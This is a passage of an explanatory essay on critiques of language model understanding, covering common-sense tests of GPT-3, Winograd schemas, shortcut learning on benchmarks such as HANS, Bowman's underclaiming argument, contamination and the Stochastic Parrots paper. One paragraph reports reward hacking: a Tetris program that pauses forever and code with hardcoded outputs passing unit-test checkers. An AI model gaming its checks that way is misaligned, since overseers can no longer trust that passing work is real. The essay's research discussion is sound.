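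A separate dispute was whether OpenAI had trained the model on the published prompts. Marcus raised the possibility in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, noting that OpenAI kept its training data secret. Alexander had checked for this by trying a similar example alongside each prompt, and found no sign of it. The re-run by Davis and Marcus is probably better evidence against a large leak of prompts into the training data. Their whole list had been online for almost two years, and a model that had learned the right answers from it should have scored well above 50%. A few famous examples could still have been in the training data.

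Neither re-run tested scaling alone. Alexander described the newer model as bigger, but OpenAI had also fine-tuned it on human examples and ratings, which may explain most of the change. Such training makes a model more likely to treat a strange story as a question that needs a sensible answer.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Also in June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a different kind of test in *The Economist*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* reports that GPT-3 gave a date in October 2017 for the second time Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, and answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no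 idea what it was talking about.

*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply by the LessWrong user rictic, added a prompt instruction to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense. GPT-3 then often picked out the absurd questions. Davis (2022) suspected that it was only separating common questions from unusual ones, and found that it also rejected unusual questions that made sense. Commenters on the post got mixed results. In one run, GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked about the size of the house where a nineteenth-century writer grew up. In another, which generated 20 candidate answers and kept the most likely one, it mostly replied that there was no record.

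One commenter explained why the instruction might make the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model might start by giving a question about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. The instruction might raise that to 1 in 3. Reaching 80% confidence from the lower starting point takes evidence that favors nonsense by a factor of about 40,000. From the higher one, it takes a factor of 8, which a crude cue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, might provide. If that is right, rictic showed that GPT-3 had some ability to spot nonsense, but less than Hofstadter was asking for.

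In December 2022 another commenter reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released, handled all of Hofstadter's questions without the special instruction, though others noted that it still made things up on other subjects. Hofstadter had written that conscious machines were at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to it. But in interviews in 2023 he said that AI's progress had shaken some of his core beliefs and that AI might soon eclipse people.

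### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hofstadter had also been an early critic of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a much more careful test of common sense that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. Davis wrote most of its questions. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

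The pairing is meant to rule out simple tricks. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will get one sentence of each pair right, so it scores 50%. Levesque also excluded pairs that word associations could solve. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The designers expected people to score close to 100%, and thought a program that scored clearly above 50% would be achieving something significant in understanding.

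At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original set reached 57.1% in 2018. A pretrained language model scored 72.5% in May 2019, and by November one fine-tuned on similar problems had reached 90.1%.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues accepted that models had beaten the test but denied that this showed common sense. One reason was that it is hard to check whether a sentence is free of helpful word associations, since that depends on which texts one counts. Another was that the questions were slow to write, at about three an hour, so the standard set has only 285 sentences. They also argued that a narrow test with a fixed format encourages people to build systems for that format. Hofstadter had predicted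 this in a 2011 email to Davis, warning that clever engineers would find "brute-force techniques" without addressing understanding. Another researcher had predicted that a smart graduate student would solve the challenge, and a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, built the first system to do much better than chance.

Some of these warnings came years before the models succeeded, so calling the verdict simple goalpost-moving would be unfair. But Marcus and Davis treated failures and successes differently. They took GPT-3's mistakes on short stories as evidence that it didn't understand the world, but did not take high scores on Winograd schemas as evidence that a model did. This is partly reasonable, because common sense is so broad that one failure shows that a model's common sense is incomplete, while success on one format shows little about the rest. It also means that no single test could have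 changed their minds. By 2022 Davis expected GPT-3 to do well on the schemas and left them out of *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, whose results he described as somewhat cherry-picked for failure.

### A missing ability or a weak one

Marcus responded to the re-runs by arguing that newer models had fixed particular examples but not the general problem, their lack of a model of the world. He gave a new example from Davis, the question of when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, with the explanation that a new cow must be born.

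*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander's response, argued that people may not have a separate world-modelling ability that is either present or absent. He put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. Nobody concludes that five-year-olds lack some part of the mind that adults have; they do the same things less well. Alexander tested only one child, and a child who gives a silly answer may be making a different kind of mistake from a model that gives the same one. Still, the comparison shows that silly answers alone aren't enough to tell whether an ability is missing or just weak.

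Alexander gave roughly even odds that pattern-matching would grow into a full model of the world as networks got bigger. He was more confident about behavior, and gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps few enough to beat a ten-year-old. Marcus predicted that he and Davis would still find plenty of errors in GPT-4, though it might take three paragraphs to trip it up instead of one. Both forecasts could be right, because a model can improve enormously and still make mistakes that a determined critic will find. Telling whether such mistakes are rare or reflect a general weakness requires an error rate on unfiltered prompts, which the 2020 tests didn't provide.

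The original prompts are no longer very useful for testing common sense. Today's leading chatbots correctly treat grape juice as safe to drink, but their training data also includes years of web pages explaining that GPT-3 got this wrong.

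## Shortcut learning in language benchmarks

Marcus and Davis looked for easy questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. Other critics took benchmarks that models had already passed and tried to show that the models had passed for the wrong reasons. Their experiments were much better controlled than the tests in the cranberry juice dispute, and gave researchers a serious reason to distrust high scores.

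*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) described many such failures as one problem. It defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them will miss a cow on a beach. Another network, which seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, had learned to identify the hospital each scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

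Geirhos and colleagues' simplest example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location, and it learns to use location. Networks are usually tested on a random part of the data set aside before training. The stars and moons are in the same corners in that part too, so all three rules get a perfect score. Only a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data, can show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing.

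### Answers that the second sentence gives away

Much of the evidence about language came from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One premise in SNLI, a standard dataset, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails that there are at least three people on a loading dock. It contradicts the claim that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks, and it is neutral on whether she is selling them to help provide for her family.

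*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reported that a simple text classifier trained only on the hypotheses labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, though the task should be impossible without the premise. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a more varied dataset, the classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

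The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one that was neutral, so they fell into habits. They often wrote contradictions by adding "not" or "nobody", or by saying that someone was sleeping. They added a purpose or a cause to neutral hypotheses, which made them longer. They used more general words in entailed ones, such as "animal" for a dog and "outdoors" for a beach. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors." Researchers call such patterns dataset artifacts.

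Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into easy ones, which the classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93% on the easy questions and 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts. The 20-point gap supports that conclusion, but a model that used only the classifier's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard questions. The 73% score therefore suggests that the model was also learning something from the premise.

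### HANS and the argument test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for particular shortcuts. They suspected that models judged entailment by whether the hypothesis reused the words of the premise, and built a dataset called HANS around three versions of this heuristic:

| Heuristic | What the model assumes | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
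| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise implies any complete clause or phrase inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the heuristics give the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, it got at least 95% of the entailment pairs right for each heuristic. On the non-entailment pairs, where guessing would have scored 50%, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent. It was wrong on every passive sentence like the one about the doctor and the actor.

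HANS is somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 97% for three linguists. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of the dataset, so they were probably not using the heuristics.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it, and a model can fit about half of the 261 with another bad rule about the word "not". Other work had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical knowledge, but training on MNLI didn't require it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored about 100%. When they left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT was perfect on the omitted sentences that swapped subject and object, but still got every passive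 wrong.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reported the most damaging result. Each question in the test gives a claim and a reason, and the test-taker must choose which of two further statements connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people.

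Niven and Kao found that statements containing "not" were right too often. They measured a cue k in two ways. Its coverage ξ is the share of questions in which only one of the two statements contains it, and its productivity π is how often that statement is the right one. Someone who follows the cue where it applies and guesses elsewhere scores

$$\xi_k \pi_k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi_k)$$

Across the whole dataset, "not" appears in only one of the two statements in 64% of questions, and that statement is correct in 61% of those cases. Choosing the statement with "not" and guessing on the remaining questions would score 57%. The same method scores only about 52% on the test questions, so BERT must have been combining many cues. Its best run still scored 71% when it saw only the two statements, without the claim or the reason.

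Niven and Kao cancelled the cues by adding a copy of each question with the claim negated, so that the other statement became the right answer. Every word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's average fell to 50% and its best run to 53%. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems a fair description of those trained models. The result is weaker evidence about what BERT could have learned, because the training set had only 1,210 questions and many of them could be answered from the cues.

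### Contrast sets and models that tie

HANS tests for shortcuts that its designers already suspected. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general check. Experts take a question from an existing test and change it slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. In one example, an astronaut's career "followed a normal progression once she was picked" by NASA. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. The edited question keeps most of the original wording and most of its accidental cues, but those cues now point to the wrong answer.

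Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on all of them than on the original tests. On DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic about a passage, the score fell from 80 to 54. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 86% to 71%. The drop was smaller for film reviews, from 94% to 84%. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited questions were not much harder for people. They noted that a contrast set can reveal faults but can't prove there are none, since nobody can write every possible variation.

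Two papers then found that models with nearly the same test score could differ greatly in how much they relied on shortcuts. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only random details of the training. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the HANS sentences that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%.

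*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of this. A training procedure is underspecified if many of the predictors it could return do about equally well on test data like the training data. The procedure can't distinguish between them, so which one it returns depends on chance, and they may behave very differently on other data. Across the paper's own 100 versions of BERT, the correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped to find one that did well on HANS.

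Underspecification differs from cases where the shortcut is the best rule for the training data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ignoring the marks would have lowered the network's score, because they carried information that wasn't otherwise in the picture. With underspecification, a predictor that avoids the shortcut scores just as well, and researchers only need a way to find it.

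### The argument against scaling

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcuts were "by no means disappearing" as datasets grew by orders of magnitude, and that pretraining on large amounts of text, as with BERT and GPT-2, had not solved the problem. Gardner and colleagues held that collecting more data in the same way would reproduce the same biases. Niven and Kao thought that stronger learners made it more important to check for shortcuts, because BERT could pick up subtler cues than older models.

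Together, these points make a good argument against trusting the benchmark gains that came with scale. If a cue appears in both the training and test data, a bigger model may just be better at finding it, and its score will rise whether or not it understands anything. The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, which Bender co-wrote, went further and cited such results as evidence that language models did not actually understand language.

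The experiments give less support to that stronger conclusion. McCoy and colleagues had traced the failures on HANS mainly to a training set with too few counterexamples, and a larger, more varied set might supply them. D'Amour and colleagues warned that the result of a stress test like HANS applies to one trained model, not to a type of network or a way of training. The proponents' argument about sums applies here too, because a shortcut is the easiest rule to learn only while the data contain few exceptions to it.

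### What larger models did

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this on two tasks. One was HANS. The other, PAWS, asks whether two questions mean the same thing when they use the same words, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" They fine-tuned their models on ordinary data for each task, MNLI for HANS and a set of question pairs called QQP for PAWS. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, later tried a 2022 version of GPT-3, with 16 ordinary examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

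| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 68 | 50 | 83 | 41 |
| BERT-base | 85 | 63 | 91 | 36 |
| BERT-large | 86 | 71 | 91 | 40 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89 | 77 | 89 | 40 |
| GPT-3 (2022 version) | 78 | 75 | 84 | 74 |

BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base. RoBERTa-large is about the size of BERT-large but was pretrained on ten times as much text. Both changes improved results on HANS but made little difference on PAWS. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) also found that the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT did consistently better on HANS than the small ones, though the small RoBERTa was more consistent than the large BERT.

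Tu and colleagues traced the gains to rare counterexamples. MNLI has 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and only the pretrained models learned from them. When Tu and colleagues removed the examples with the most overlap, about 6% of the counterexamples they had ranked, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not lower their accuracy. In these experiments, pretrained models still needed counterexamples to unlearn most of the shortcut, but a few were enough. For PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complicated, the 247 counterexamples in QQP were apparently too few. These results support the critics' view that the data matter, but scale could also help, since a larger and more varied dataset will usually contain more counterexamples.

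The fine-tuned models then seem to have levelled off on HANS. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports 76% for the largest ALBERT model, and 79% after training on data with many of the cues removed. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of HANS, so a model can score 76% overall by getting all of that half right and only 52% of the rest.

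Si and colleagues stressed that GPT-3's score fell only 2 points from MNLI to HANS, while RoBERTa's fell 12. The drop was small partly because GPT-3 did worse on MNLI, and its HANS score was no better than RoBERTa's. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) adds that GPT-3 still did substantially worse on the HANS examples where the heuristics fail. The PAWS result is much more impressive, because GPT-3 scored 74% and the fine-tuned models had scored below chance. GPT-3 also lost less on the BoolQ contrast set, falling from 86% to 80% while RoBERTa fell from 86% to 71%.

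Size may not have been the reason. A model given 16 examples has far less opportunity to learn the habits of a dataset's writers than one fine-tuned on nearly 400,000. Moving from fine-tuning to prompting may have removed some shortcuts by itself, although it was possible only because larger models could learn from a prompt.

### Bowman's reply

By 2021 Samuel Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University, thought researchers had overcorrected. He was not hostile to this research, having led the creation of SNLI and co-written the paper by Gururangan and colleagues. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* he accepted that hype about language models was a real problem, but argued that many papers now made them seem less capable than they were.

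One cause was that researchers cited old failures as if they applied to new models. His main example was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. They had added distracting sentences to the passages, which fooled the models of the time but not people. Later papers cited this as a weakness of current systems, including an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, one of the creators of HANS. But the models in the experiment dated from before pretraining was common, and newer ones did much better. These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one:

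| Test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-base (2018) | XLNet-base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Adversarial set 1 | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Adversarial set 2 | 50 | 72 | 77 |

Errors on the adversarial sets had fallen by about half in two years, but XLNet still scored 12 to 20 points lower with the distracting sentences than without them. Bowman could find no results for newer models.

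Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. He didn't blame the researchers, because careful analysis takes time. But anyone reading the literature would compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of models almost three years older. On one version of the Winograd schemas, for example, BERT scored slightly below chance and a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

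Bowman's other main target was adversarially collected tests, for which researchers keep only the questions that a particular model got wrong. A model that answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly will miss 1,000 out of 100,000, and it will score zero on a test made of those 1,000. A similar model will also do badly on that test, however capable it is. Because people disagree about the right answer to some questions, someone could even build a test on which a careful human scores zero. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability, though he thought it was a separate issue whether they can still rank models.

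He proposed that anyone who reports a model's failure should make three things clear:

- what kind of model failed
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best current model
- whether the test was deliberately set up to trick that model or one like it

He had no matching rule for successes, and explained that researchers usually check whether a new model repeats an old one's successes but rarely whether it repeats the failures.

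Bowman thought underclaiming was harmful as well as inaccurate. Companies can see that a model works for their purposes, so they will stop listening to researchers who say it understands nothing, even when those researchers warn that it is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems.

The complaint about old models seems right, and it applies to most of the experiments described here, which used BERT or models of the same generation. The complaint about adversarial tests applies less widely. McCoy and colleagues wrote the HANS templates to test a hypothesis, and the heuristics give the right answer on half of the examples. Gardner and colleagues deliberately wrote their contrast sets without using models. Scores on those tests are meaningful, but they are weak evidence about models that nobody has tested.

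### Contamination and shortcuts in newer models

Today's leading chatbots correctly handle the HANS example about the doctor who was paid by the actor, but we can no longer learn much from this because HANS has been on the public web since 2019. Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, as some Winograd schemas did with GPT-3. Contamination differs from shortcut learning because a model can memorise an answer without using any general rule, but both produce scores that don't carry over to new questions.

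The HANS experiments give some idea of how much contamination could matter. Training BERT on 30,000 similar examples, none of them in the test, raised its score on the hard half from far below chance to about 100%. Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data would leave all such examples in. But although HANS and PAWS had been public for three years when Si and colleagues tested GPT-3, its scores of around 75% don't look like those of a model that had memorised the answers.

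Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of the leading models, so they check for contamination indirectly. They can keep a test private, write new questions after a model is trained, or alter old ones, as researchers later did with school maths problems. A clearly lower score on new questions of the same difficulty suggests that memorisation had raised the original score. Problems that nobody had solved when the model was trained are even safer, because no answer existed to leak.

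The artifacts are still present. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that words such as "not", "nobody" and "never" still let a model that sees only the hypothesis predict contradictions with high confidence. The paper's method gives less weight to examples that such a model can solve, though leaving the method out lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label model-written hypotheses without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's data did better on other models' data than on SNLI, so model-written hypotheses may share artifacts of their own.

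Larger models can also pick up a shortcut from the prompt. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 eight example questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, each with the answer that this couldn't be determined. GPT-3 then got 99.9% of such questions right, but only 13% of answerable ones. With a more balanced set of examples, it got 76% of the answerable questions right. The first set underspecified the task, since "always say it can't be determined" fits all eight examples, and a person might have drawn the same conclusion. *DecodingTrust* (2023) built misleading patterns from HANS into prompt examples, and some of them lowered the accuracy of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead, which is at least consistent with the problem shrinking as models improve.

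Reinforcement learning also allows shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so it could never lose. Training reasoning models carries a similar risk. A checker that only runs a set of unit tests will reward a program that has the expected outputs written into it, as well as one that solves the problem.

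## The "stochastic parrots" paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether anyone should be building ever larger language models, while the critics of GPT-3's common sense and of language benchmarks asked whether such models could do what people said they could. Emily Bender wrote it with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team together, and Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student in linguistics. Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". They presented it in March 2021 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It surveys existing research and contains no new data or experiments. Most of its objections would stand even if bigger models were more capable.

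"Stochastic" means involving chance, as when a language model draws its next token at random from the likely ones. Bender and colleagues describe such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. It uses probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning", a point they took from the octopus argument. They say the resulting text does not rest on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Readers supply the coherence, because they look for an intended meaning even when nobody intended one.

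### The dispute at Google

Most people heard about the paper before they could read it. According to Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), the paper began as a Twitter conversation between her and Gebru and grew to seven co-authors, five of them at Google. It passed Google's internal approval process before submission. In late November 2020, Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked what exactly the company objected to, and on December 2, by Bender's account, Google fired her.

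Google said that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff that she had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone who had reviewed the paper, and had said she would otherwise agree on a leaving date. Google refused the conditions and accepted what it called her resignation. Dean also wrote that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, and that the paper ignored recent work on efficiency and on reducing bias. Gebru has always denied that she resigned. The two sides agree on much of the sequence of events and differ mainly on whether her conditional offer to leave was a resignation.

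Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and moved confidential files out of the company. The other three Google co-authors took their names off the paper. The conference's first reviewers had finished before the story broke, so they weren't reacting to the publicity.

### Energy, money and who pays

Bender and colleagues took their emissions figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. Developing one translation model had supposedly emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The developers had used neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs. Each extra 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translations, cost about $150,000 in computing with that method.

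"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objected that the environmental harm from large language models fell on people unlikely to benefit from them. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, and floods had just hit 800,000 people in Sudan, but nobody was building large models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Training was also too expensive for most researchers.

A month later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the figure from Google's records. The search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the estimate was 88 times too high. Strubell's team had assumed that the search trained full-size models, but it had used small stand-in tasks and scaled up only the best designs. That mistake accounts for a factor of about 19, and Google's efficient chips and data centre account for the rest. The $150,000 figure came from the same search,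 so it was presumably too high as well.

Their method for any training run is simple:

$$\text{kWh} = \frac{\text{hours} \times \text{processors} \times \text{watts per processor} \times \text{PUE}}{1000}$$

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. For GPT-3, 10,000 processors drew 330 watts each for 14.8 days, with a PUE of 1.10. That comes to about 1,290 megawatt-hours (MWh). Multiplying by the average emissions of American electricity, 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour, gives roughly 550 tonnes. The results for several systems were:

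| System | Parameters (billions) | Energy (MWh) | Net emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture search | 0.064 per model | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Meena | 2.6 | 232 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard | 619 | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 179 | 59 |

Bender and colleagues had therefore chosen a bad example, but training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure. That is as much as 110 average people emit in a year, or about three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Most of Patterson's co-authors worked for Google, including Dean, and their figures leave out the manufacture of the chips. I would still trust measured power over an outsider's guess, and there is a clear explanation for the corrected search figure.

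The wrong number kept circulating. *Stochastic Parrots*, a sympathetic magazine article by Sánchez García and Gasser, gave 284 tonnes of CO2 as the emissions from training a large language model, without mentioning a neural architecture search. Bender's slides did much the same in September 2022, more than a year after the correction.

Bender and colleagues had also noted that running a model could use far more energy than training it, and Patterson and colleagues cited an Nvidia estimate that 80–90% of machine-learning work was running models. In 2021 they could still write that the feared explosion in data-centre electricity use had not happened, since consumption had risen only 6% from 2010 while computing capacity grew by 550%.

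That is no longer true. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023. These totals cover every kind of computing, but both organisations expect AI to drive much of the growth.

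The energy needed for each task has meanwhile fallen sharply. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year before. At that rate, the electricity that trained GPT-3 would answer about 5.4 billion prompts. But ChatGPT alone was receiving around 2.5 billion messages a day by then, so the same electricity would last about two days. Long reasoning and agent tasks use much more than a median prompt. The paper's worry about total energy use has therefore held up well, despite the efficiency gains and the error in its main example.

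The argument about who benefits has held up less well. Google Translate added Dhivehi in 2022, using a large multilingual model that learned from Dhivehi text without translated examples. Scale helped a small language because the model could reuse what it had learned from other languages. Most small languages still get much worse service than English. Training a leading model also costs more than a university can pay, though researchers can now download strong models that someone else trained.

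### Web text and dominant views

Bender and colleagues argued that a huge dataset is not necessarily diverse, because every stage of collecting it leaves people out. Some have no internet access, and harassment drives others off the big sites. GPT-2's training pages came from links on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8–15% were women or girls. Developers then filtered the pages they collected. Those who built C4, one large dataset, removed any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. This filter would also remove pages written by and for gay and transgender people.

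They concluded from this that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. The figures on who uses Reddit are only indirect evidence for that, since not all young men hold such views. The point about filtering was easier to check, and Jesse Dodge and colleagues confirmed it later in 2021. They found that C4's word list removed 42% of the documents they classified as African American English, compared with 6% of those they classified as white-aligned English.

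Studies of newer models suggest that training has done more to hide bias than to remove it. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models said positive things about African Americans when asked directly, but matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations in eight models that usually passed explicit tests of bias. The studies relied on word associations and made-up decisions, so they provide little evidence of how often bias affects real decisions.

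The "dominant view" also turned out to depend on both web text and companies' training choices. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings had moved towards the opinions of liberal and well-educated Americans, and that people over 65 were among the groups the models represented worst. The second finding supports the paper's concern about older people.

Bender and colleagues warned of "value-lock", in which models preserve old attitudes because even large corporations probably couldn't afford to retrain them often enough. This prediction about cost was wrong. Leading companies now release new models several times a year, and many chatbots look up recent web pages, though these updates may not reflect the views of social movements.

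### Datasets too large to document

The paper's most practical idea was "documentation debt", which developers incur when they collect data without recording what is in it. The dataset may become too large to document afterwards, leaving the people it harms with no way to trace the cause. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document.

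Audits of large datasets have supported the paper's criticism. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse among the links in LAION-5B, a dataset of over five billion captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. Its maintainers withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year. Abeba Birhane and colleagues compared two related datasets of 400 million and two billion items, and found the rate of hateful content in captions to be nearly 12% higher in the larger one. In 2025 Rachel Hong and colleagues checked about 0.1% of CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion items, and found thousands of images with personal information, including passports and credit cards.

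Bender and colleagues did not discuss copyright, although copyright claims have become the most expensive consequence of careless data collection. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Another judge ruled for Meta the same week, while suggesting that authors with better evidence of lost sales might win. That September Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. The paper did raise a similar risk, that users could extract training data, including personal details, from a model.

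Few AI developers have adopted the proposed remedy. The average score on Stanford's yearly index of transparency among AI developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. A group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI tried something like the remedy in 2025 with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. Models with seven billion parameters trained on it roughly matched Meta's models of that size from 2023. Well-documented data can therefore produce a decent model, but nobody has shown that it can produce a leading one, and a company that followed the advice in 2021 would probably have fallen behind.

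### Research effort drawn away from understanding

Bender and colleagues thought that language models were taking time and talent from better work. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Much of the effort went into beating tests of language understanding, and then into writing new tests once models had beaten the old ones. They cited the shortcut experiments and the octopus argument, and asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path".

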